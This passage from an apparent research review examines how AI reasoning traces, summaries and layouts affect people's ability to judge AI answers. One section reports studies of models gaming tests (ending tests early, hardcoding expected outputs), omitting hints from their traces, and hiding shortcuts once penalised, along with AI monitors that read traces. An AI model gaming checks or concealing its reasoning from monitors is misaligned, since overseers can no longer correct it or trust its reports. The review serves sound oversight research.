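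Participants rated their confidence after each question and estimated their total score at the end. The researchers promised them an extra 40 pence if the estimate was exactly right.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
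| Confidence in each answer (0–100) | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace scored about 0.7 points lower than the other groups, or roughly half a standard deviation. Yet their estimates of their own scores were almost identical to those of the answer-only group, so they overestimated themselves more because they did worse, not because they felt surer. Fernandes and colleagues write that traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance, but neither the estimates nor the confidence ratings differed significantly between the groups.

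Trust rose significantly with both the trace and the summary, and people also found the chat more interesting and exciting. But neither helped them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUC of their confidence ratings was between 0.56 and 0.59 in all three groups, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A further analysis linked overestimation more strongly to enjoyment of the chat than to trust in the AI. The researchers think people took a fluent, pleasant exchange as a sign that they were doing well. But participants rated their enjoyment after the task, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed the chat more for that reason.

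In the full-trace group, 35% of participants said they used the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21% said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning, compared with 29% in the summary group. About a tenth of the full-trace group complained that the text was too long or confusing, and one person asked the AI to "dumb it down". The differences between the groups are modest, but they may help explain why the full-trace group's score moved towards the 5 points that copying the AI's answers would earn.

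### How far to trust the result

The groups differed in the model they used as well as the length of the text they saw. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b because GPT-5 doesn't expose its traces, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers picked questions on which both models did equally well, but the models may still write differently and make different kinds of mistakes. Participants could also send unlimited follow-up messages, which GPT-5 may have handled better.

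The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, since it gave people time to form their own answer before they saw the AI's. If so, the drop in scores understates the harm done by the full trace. But anyone who didn't press the button had to work out the model's conclusion from a long text that included any ideas the model had dropped. An experiment that gave everyone the same model and the same button would settle the question. Until then, the drop from 6.18 to 5.46 is only moderate evidence that full traces make people's answers worse.

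The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. The summary raised trust and left the score unchanged. But because half of the AI's answers were wrong, a summary that only made people readier to accept any answer could also leave the total score unchanged. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) included both traces and summaries among its five conditions, and its AI was also right on half of the problems.

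In another LSAT experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations from a language model greatly raised accuracy. The results may differ because an explanation written for readers gives them more to check than a summary of the model's reasoning trace. The experiments also used different AI systems and questions, so this is only a guess.

The extra text also took time. The study lasted 43 minutes on average with the answer alone, 51 with the full trace and 59 with the summary. Some of the extra time went on rating questions that only the trace and summary groups answered. But those two groups answered the same questions, and the full-trace group finished sooner despite having more to read. Many of them probably skimmed the trace, although GPT-5 may also have been slower to reply. Skimming would also explain why the full-trace group didn't report a higher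 workload, when Bhambri and colleagues' participants found full traces so demanding.

### When the overseer knows something the AI does not

Overseers often have information that the AI lacks. For example, the programmer may know that the shop promised certain customers a full refund last month, and an explanation that omits the promise can still sound convincing. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether visible reasoning makes people neglect what only they know.

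In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each of 40 candidates would be hired. Every candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave the most weight to personality determined the outcome. Participants and the AI could learn from the same ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, neither participants nor the AI saw the personality rating. For the other 20, participants saw it and were told that the AI didn't. Participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

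One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group read one line of reasoning leading to it, and a third read three separate ones. The researchers generated the traces with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then streamlined them, much as commercial products do.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
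| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants in every group used the personality rating and became more accurate. But those who read reasoning still agreed with the AI more often, although they knew it lacked the most important fact, and they gained less from having that fact. They had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so the effect can't simply come from people using the AI to avoid thinking about the case.

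"Crowding out" may be slightly too strong a term for this. The reasoning made people somewhat more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when agreeing with the AI was usually a good idea. That left them less room to improve, which could explain part of the difference of two to three points. The higher agreement on the last 20 candidates doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that the reasoning led people to defer too much.

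Chen and colleagues found that the length of the reasoning made almost no difference to agreement, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident after longer explanations. The extra reasoning in Chen and colleagues' study may have added little, since it reached the same conclusion. The text also appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read, so participants may not have taken in much of the longer version. Both versions were summaries, so the study provides good evidence about two lengths of summary but can't show whether people would have trusted the AI less after seeing the doubts and false starts in a raw trace.

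### What a complete-looking trace can leave out

Researchers call a trace faithful if it gives a true account of how the model reached its answer. An overseer often doesn't need a faithful trace, because an answer that follows from correct steps is right however the model found it. But faithfulness matters when people use the trace to decide what to leave unchecked.

Suppose the coding agent makes its tests pass by writing the expected refund for the test order directly into the code. If the trace includes this step, the programmer can find the fault just by reading the trace. If it includes only sensible work on discounts, a programmer who reads it carefully may be less likely to find the fault than one who skips it and tries another order.

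In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The rest of the time, the trace gave other reasons or left the hint out, and a reader who hadn't seen the hint couldn't have noticed the omission.

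Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggests that the models leaned towards "yes" and built arguments to fit. The rate of this pattern was as high as 13% in models in public use, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

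Pairs of opposite questions reveal only unfaithfulness that ends in a contradiction, so the result doesn't show that Claude's traces are faithful 99.96% of the time. The same model rarely mentioned the hints in the hint experiment, where the researchers already knew what had changed the answer. An overseer rarely has either kind of evidence. The researchers who asked the opposite questions also found models using subtly illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a rigorous proof, which is a more direct danger to someone checking the answer.

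Training can make traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which the model was penalised for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

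If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the reasoning, there would be about 126 at the end, 46 of them not mentioned. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, since they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without it. OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025, when a model penalised for thoughts about cheating stopped writing about it but kept cheating.

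These results are a reason to withhold the raw trace from ordinary users. If customers read it, a company will be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, and the trace could lose the evidence that makes it useful. With a separate summary for users, the company can polish that without changing the trace.

Some reasoning may never appear in words. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. The more a model does this, the less an overseer can learn from its trace, even if the trace is accurate and complete.

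### People rarely notice what is missing

Readers might still protect themselves if they could tell that something was missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table's last column gives d′, calculated from the rates in the table.

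| | Reported an error | d′ against intact reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intact reasoning | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

People recognised missing steps only about half as well as the other faults. Missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the reasoning that AI models produce by themselves. A confident tone made people less likely to report any error, though it didn't change how much they said they trusted the AI.

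The wording of the question may have made missing steps look harder to find than they are, because someone could notice a gap and still answer that the reasoning contained no "factual or logical error". Moral questions also don't have the clear answers that a refund rule gives, and a programmer who knows the rule may notice more easily that the trace never applied it. Still, it makes sense that missing steps are harder to find than contradictions, because a contradiction is visible on the page, whereas a reader can only notice a missing step if they already know it should be there.

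### Why longer reasoning helps AI monitors more than people

A company can also give the trace to an AI monitor, a second model that reads it to predict, for example, whether the first model cheated or relied on a hint. OpenAI tested such monitors in 13 evaluations and found they did better when the first model had reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, reading the trace also worked much better than seeing only the model's actions and final output. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports the same advantage for a monitor that checked coding agents for cheating. According to Naru News, when an agent cheated by ending the tests early so that they appeared to pass, the monitor caught 60% of cases from the actions alone and 95% when it also read the trace.

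A smaller model that reasons at length can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. It needs more computing power, but OpenAI suggests this is worthwhile because the model is easier to monitor. OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped monitors, but less when the monitors saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. Models apparently revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user, which is a reason to be careful with the justifications they give users.

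These results need not contradict the experiments on people, where more reasoning brought no benefit, because the two kinds of experiment changed different things. OpenAI varied how long the model reasoned, so a longer trace could contain information that a shorter one lacked. Chen and colleagues varied how much of the model's completed reasoning people saw. A model that reasons for longer may well leave more evidence, but people may still do no better when given all of it to read.

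The monitors also had an easier task, because they were looking for a particular kind of behaviour and a model that cheats on purpose often writes about it first. Models don't flag their honest mistakes this way. A coding agent that has misunderstood the refund rule will write a long trace based on the wrong rule, and searching it for suspicious remarks won't help the programmer.

An automated monitor can process thousands of pages of reasoning, and OpenAI found that monitors improved when they used more computing power. A human overseer given a trace of several pages, however, tends to skim it or accept its conclusion. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that finding the faulty step also depends on how the trace is laid out.

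People may misunderstand a trace even when they read it closely. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from traces for simple arithmetic problems to see whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. They asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had affected a later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and those with more experience of AI did no better.

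In one example, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model would have started planning what to work out first. Most readers would expect the sentence to depend on the restatement of the problem, which gave the length of the sprints.

This test is narrow. Removing a sentence may change what the model writes next without changing its final answer, and an overseer can check whether a sprint is 60 metres without knowing why the model mentioned it. The result matters more to someone who wants to know why the model reached its answer, because the explanation that seems obvious from the text may be wrong.

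AI monitors also miss some flaws in reasoning. Park and colleagues had AI models check the same reasoning as their human participants. The models were very good at finding contradictions and invented details but much less reliable at finding missing steps. A monitor with access to the full trace can therefore still overlook a reason that the model left out.

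## How the layout of reasoning steps affects error-finding

Rearranging the steps of a trace can make it easier to check without removing any of them. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, argued that a text and a diagram can contain the same information but take different amounts of work to use. They compared this to the way computers can store the same data in several forms that suit different kinds of processing. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the idea to a 1970s debate in psychology about whether the mind contains image-like representations. A text presents statements one after another, while a diagram arranges items on the page and often shows what a reader of the text would have to work out. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, the written directions and the highlighted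 path described the same route, but only the path let people see easily that the route went through a wall.

Suppose a customer buys four mugs at £10 each with a 20% discount and then returns one. The table shows three ways to lay out the refund calculation.

| Layout | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain steps | Four mugs at £10 cost £40. The 20% discount takes off £8, so the customer paid £32. One mug is a quarter of the order, so the refund is £8. |
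| Plan and execution | Plan: find the full price, subtract the discount, then divide by the number of mugs. Execution: 4 × £10 = £40. £40 − £8 = £32. £32 ÷ 4 = £8, so the refund is £8. |
| Subproblems | What was the full price? 4 × £10 = £40. What did the customer pay? £40 − £8 = £32. How much of that was for one mug? £32 ÷ 4 = £8, so the refund is £8. |

The arithmetic is the same in all three. The planned version lets a reader judge the approach before looking at any numbers, but it describes every operation twice. If the agent forgot the discount, the plain version would lack one step, but the planned version would lack it in both the plan and the execution, so a reader could reasonably point to either place as the error.

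### Plain steps, plans and subproblems

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong) tested these three layouts and three others on 50 students. GPT-5 wrote the solutions to school mathematics problems, logic puzzles and questions that require combining several facts. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that it solved correctly in every layout, then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Each student looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six layouts in random order.

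The table gives the results for four of the layouts. In the template layout, the model fills in a general method taken from similar problems. The second column includes only students who named a particular step as faulty.

| | Noticed that something was wrong | Named the right step | False alarms on correct solutions | Votes for "most helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
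| Plan and execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Filled-in template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

The layout made almost no difference to whether students noticed an error. By the usual formula, d′ would be about 2.8 for plain steps and 2.6 for plans, both far higher than in most of the experiments on explanations. Students saw the same problem six times, while an overseer usually gets only one version. This repetition may explain the high values, because a wrong number in one version would stand out next to the others.

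The false alarms are weak evidence against plans, because the difference from plain steps is only three judgements. The difference in finding the faulty step is less likely to be due to chance, but the researchers planted only six errors in plain solutions and six in planned ones. If two or three of the planned solutions showed the same mistake in both the plan and the execution, some students may have lost credit for naming the place that wasn't scored as correct.

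None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in a planned solution chose the right description of the error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it among plain steps. Plans may make errors harder to understand, but the errors planted in the planned solutions may also have been harder to classify.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of layout from the effect of the amount of detail. Each layout came from a different prompt, so length, wording and level of detail varied too, as Lim, Shin and Hong acknowledge. The solutions averaged only about four steps, and a plan could be much more useful in a trace of several pages, where readers need a way to find the relevant part.

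### An interface that connects the steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) controlled the content more tightly in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They labelled the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, then had a model turn the same labelled material into four formats. The problems were again school mathematics, with four to seven steps per solution.

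One of the four formats was ordinary text. The other three were interactive, with the problem and a short summary of its key quantities on the left of the screen and the solution on the right. Each quantity had the same colour throughout, so readers could quickly trace a number in a calculation back to its source. Buttons let them move forwards and backwards through the solution. The interactive text version kept the solution in sentences, another presented it as lines of simple code, and the third was a graph that showed each quantity as a box, with lines showing which operations led from one to the next.

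The researchers randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one format each. Everyone judged ten solutions, nine of them wrong, and named the faulty step when they thought there was one.

| | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
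| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, better than any of the groups. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides very little evidence about false alarms. The second column is more convincing, because nobody can find the faulty step just by being suspicious. All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on this measure.

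Interactive text had a 13-point advantage over ordinary text in helping people find the faulty step, about two thirds of the graph's 19-point advantage. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from features that the interactive formats share, such as the colours and the summary next to the solution, though the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The code version, unlike the other two interactive formats, didn't hide the later steps, yet people did about as well with it as with interactive text, so showing one step at a time may not be essential.

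The time savings are less certain. Individual times varied by about 40 seconds, and no two formats differed by a statistically significant amount. Zhou and colleagues also report identical overall test results for accuracy, time and finding the faulty step, which is probably a copying error in at least two of the three cases.

### Why structure helped in one study and not the other

One experiment added a written plan, which gives the reader more sentences to read and match with the calculations. The other used interactive formats that left the steps as they were but made it easier to trace a number back to its source. Larkin and Simon thought a good diagram could save readers this kind of searching.

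A plan may also lead people to check whether the steps make sense instead of whether the agent carried them out correctly. Someone who reads "subtract the discount, then divide by the number of mugs" can find this sensible and still miss that the agent subtracted the wrong amount. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw this happen with an AI agent that looks up information on the web. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

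In one study, 12 employees of a technology company reviewed an AI agent's finished work using three layouts. A flowchart showed the actions the agent had taken, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The full trace was always available. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But each layout was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart's lower score may reflect harder tasks.

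A graph did best in one experiment and a flowchart did worst in another, but they showed different information. The graph of a mathematics solution contained the actual calculations, so the error was on the screen. The flowchart summarised what the agent did and could leave out how it went wrong. For example, a box labelled "find the child's ticket price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

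Directing readers' attention to parts of an answer can do harm even when the words stay the same. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. They showed 63 students answers with these marks as coloured highlights, or the same answers without highlights, and allowed at most two minutes per answer.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
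|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

The highlights made students faster and more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Students also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1). At these rates, highlights would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues had the model choose what to highlight, so a fact it missed could stay unmarked. An answer could also look well supported because it used the highlighted facts, even if it used them wrongly.

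Colour was also part of the interactive formats that helped people find errors, so its effect must depend on the circumstances. Participants using those formats had to name the faulty step, and after a few solutions they probably expected most of them to be wrong. The students who saw highlights only had to accept or reject each answer, and about half of the answers were right. The kind of error may matter too. The wrong answers with highlights were the models' own mistakes, whereas Lim, Shin and Hong used planted errors, as did Zhou and colleagues. A planted error is often a single wrong step in an otherwise sound solution, and a reader can find it by tracing each number to its source. If a model solves a different problem from the one posed, its answer may be wrong even though a reader can trace every number.

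Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also used an agent's own mistakes to test a more polished interface, which attached the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new interface (4.8 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.6). The checklist was based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent wrongly reported having met it. This would explain why people became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

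### Traces with a hundred steps

Real traces are much longer than the solutions in these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per trace. Their interface groups the sentences into sections with short summaries, draws lines from each step to the steps that depend on it, and marks suspected errors in red. A mathematics student used it to follow a wrong answer back through a 97-step trace to a subtraction in which the model failed to borrow from the thousands.

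The 16 people who tried the interface rated it 6.25 out of 7 for finding faulty steps, but the study didn't measure how well anyone did with plain text. Some participants struggled with the graph because so many lines crossed that it was hard to tell which steps were connected. A graph that helps with seven boxes may therefore not help with 150.

Automatic warnings could show people where to look, but false warnings add work. The program that Chen and colleagues built caught 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of its warnings were right, so a user would have to dismiss about two false warnings for every real one. The researchers accepted the false warnings because someone who doesn't trust the program to catch most errors has to search the whole trace anyway.

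### Whether to build what people prefer

Lim, Shin and Hong conclude that people's preferences don't match their performance, since plans got the most votes and plain steps gave the best results. But plans won by only 13 votes to 11, and the students' answers to narrower questions were more informative. Sixteen students said plain steps made wrong steps easiest to detect, while 6 chose plans. Thirteen said subproblems made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, while 10 chose plain steps and 5 chose plans. This fits fairly well with how often they found the faulty step in each layout.

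When asked which layout made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 students chose plans and 4 chose plain steps. Plans may have been popular because they made students feel sure of their verdicts, which is a poor reason to choose a layout for overseers.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who used the graph gave it the highest ratings for understanding the solution and spotting mistakes, and they also found the most errors. However, each person rated only the format they had used, so the ratings don't show whether people would choose the graph over the alternatives.

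The people who reviewed the web agent's work liked the checklist best overall and were most accurate with it. But when asked which display would best help them check an answer, they ranked the agent's full trace first because of its detail. In an earlier test with that trace, the agent made up the child's ticket price in one answer to the aquarium question, and only three of the six people who got that answer noticed.

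## Whether experts and novices need different amounts of detail

Most of the experiments on layout used school mathematics problems that participants could probably have solved without help. Real overseers differ much more in what they know, and the teaching research suggests that the amount of detail they need should depend on that knowledge. A few experiments on AI outputs are relevant to this prediction, but the ones that come closest to testing it are too small to confirm or refute it.

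### What a direct test needs

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its senior and junior programmers should get different explanations. It could give people in both groups short or long explanations at random, for some fixes that work and some that don't, then calculate how much the longer explanations improve discrimination (d′) in each group. Statisticians call the difference between the two improvements an interaction. The expertise reversal effect is an interaction of this kind.

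The shop should compare experts' and novices' discrimination, meaning how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, because extra detail can affect the two groups' accuracy differently even when neither has become better or worse at judging. Experts and novices often start with different thresholds for accepting advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that experts tend to reject good advice in favour of their own judgement, while novices tend to follow bad advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, for example, expert examiners were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had suggested the right one.

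Suppose the AI is right half of the time and both groups have a d′ of 1, but the experts start with a threshold (c) of 0.5 and the novices with −0.5. Both groups then judge 67% of outputs correctly. If a longer explanation lowers everyone's c by 0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged, the experts' accuracy rises to 69% and the novices' falls to 62%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that experts need more detail than novices, even though the explanation only made both groups more willing to accept outputs.

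Researchers also can't assign expertise at random unless they teach it themselves. Senior programmers may be older or more confident than junior ones, and either difference could change how they respond to a long explanation.

### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose each person judges enough outputs to estimate their d′, and these values have a standard deviation of 1 among people in the same condition. If half of N people get short explanations and half get long ones, the standard error (the typical chance error) of the difference in mean d′ is 2/√N. Testing whether this difference depends on expertise means comparing four groups of N/4 people. The variances of the four group means add, so the standard error of this interaction is 4/√N.

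An experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error, at the usual 5% significance level. To have that chance, it needs the following numbers of people.

| What the researchers want to detect | Size in d′ | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Long explanations help on average | 0.4 | 196 |
| Long explanations help novices more than experts | 0.4 | 784 |
| Long explanations help novices slightly more than experts | 0.2 | 3,136 |

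Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. The last row would apply if long explanations improved d′ by 0.5 for novices and 0.3 for experts.

A full reversal is easier to detect. If long explanations raised novices' d′ by 0.4 and lowered experts' by 0.4, the interaction would be 0.8, and a sample of 196 people would be enough. In the meta-analysis of teaching experiments, the effects were 0.505 standard deviations for novices and −0.428 for experts, and an interaction that large would require about 144 people. So a fairly ordinary experiment should be able to detect an effect if detail harms experts as much as it helps novices, but not if experts merely benefit a little less.

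These figures assume that half of the participants are experts. If only one in ten is, the required sample rises from 784 people to almost 2,200. For comparison, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found a median of 86 participants, even after excluding studies with fewer than 30.

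When researchers have too few people to test directly whether two groups differ, they often test each group separately and compare the results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice with or without marks on the X-ray. The marks improved accuracy by 5.66 points among physicians who weren't radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). The difference between these effects is 2.25 points, with a margin of error of about ±7 points when calculated from the p-values, so the results don't establish that only the non-radiologists benefited. The main analysis had no interaction term to test whether the effect of the marks depended on expertise. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the marks would have made physicians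 more likely to accept a mistake.

The same problem arises when researchers compare right and wrong outputs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations significantly raised agreement with right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. The two effects did not differ significantly in a direct test (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

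An improvement in discrimination is thus an interaction between the explanation and whether the output is right, and comparing experts with novices adds a third factor. This is not obvious in the calculation above because it starts from each person's d′, which is less precise the fewer outputs that person judged. For someone who judges four right answers and four wrong ones, d′ has a standard deviation of about 0.9 from chance alone.

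### Five kinds of explanation for hard science problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who could follow a solution but mostly couldn't produce one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of which were correct. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four chosen at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

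The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- the answer with a justification of up to 250 words
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it

The last two columns of the table come from the acceptance rates.

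| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper's table only weakly supports its abstract's claims that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. Their d′ and accuracy were about the same as those of people who saw two-sided explanations. In the paper's regression, the odds of a correct verdict with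 a trace were 1.01 times the odds with a two-sided explanation.

Both the two-sided explanation and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation did so. The contrast they draw fits the justification best, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but also raised acceptance of wrong ones by 4. People accepted significantly more wrong answers with the justification than with a two-sided explanation.

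Two-sided explanations appear to have one advantage over the trace. People became better at judging with both, but with the trace they also became more willing to accept fixes. Someone who oversees automatic refunds, where accepting a broken fix can be very expensive, might reasonably prefer two-sided explanations even though both gave the same accuracy.

All these differences are uncertain, however. The margin of error is roughly ±0.35 for each d′ and about ±0.5 for the 0.41 gap between the trace and the answer alone. In the regression, two-sided explanations led to significantly better accuracy than the answer alone (p = 0.032), but in the paper's simpler comparison, that difference could be anywhere from −2.6 to 17.0 points.

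The two-sided explanation could also be twice as long as the justification, so its benefit might come from the extra text rather than the opposing argument. In one example from the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was a list of possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, with no claim that the AI had made any of them. A reader who knows calculus can check the answer for these mistakes, but the list only gives other readers a reason to doubt a correct answer.

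The good result for full traces is surprising because traces lowered people's scores in the LSAT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. Palod and colleagues used one model's answers throughout, so their comparison is cleaner. Their result makes it more likely that the different model or the extra button in the LSAT experiment caused part of the drop in scores.

A trace could help by looking bad when the answer is wrong. In 43.5% of cases, participants said the trace had not helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 56% when they found the trace helpful.

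### When people said they already knew the answer

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows how accurately they then judged the AI's answer. The brackets give the number of judgements, worked out from the paper's percentages and totals.

| | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
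|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| Justification | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

The pattern looks like an expertise reversal. People who said they knew the answer judged best with no explanation or a summary, and worse with the full trace. People who thought they might solve the problem did poorly with a summary and about 10 points better with the trace. Those who couldn't solve it did better with a summary or the trace than with the answer alone, with little difference between the two.

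But the 63.6% for the full trace appears to be 7 correct verdicts out of 11. Two more correct verdicts would have raised it to 82%, the highest figure in the table. The AI seems to have been wrong in only four of the 11 cases, which is far too few to measure how well people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The trace and the summary are the best pair for testing the amount of detail, because the summary is a shortened version of the trace. Among people who said they knew the answer, accuracy was 16 points lower with the trace than with the summary. Among everyone else, it was 6 points higher. These two effects differ by about 21 points, but the margin of error is about ±34 points, and it would be wider if the calculation accounted for each person making several judgements.

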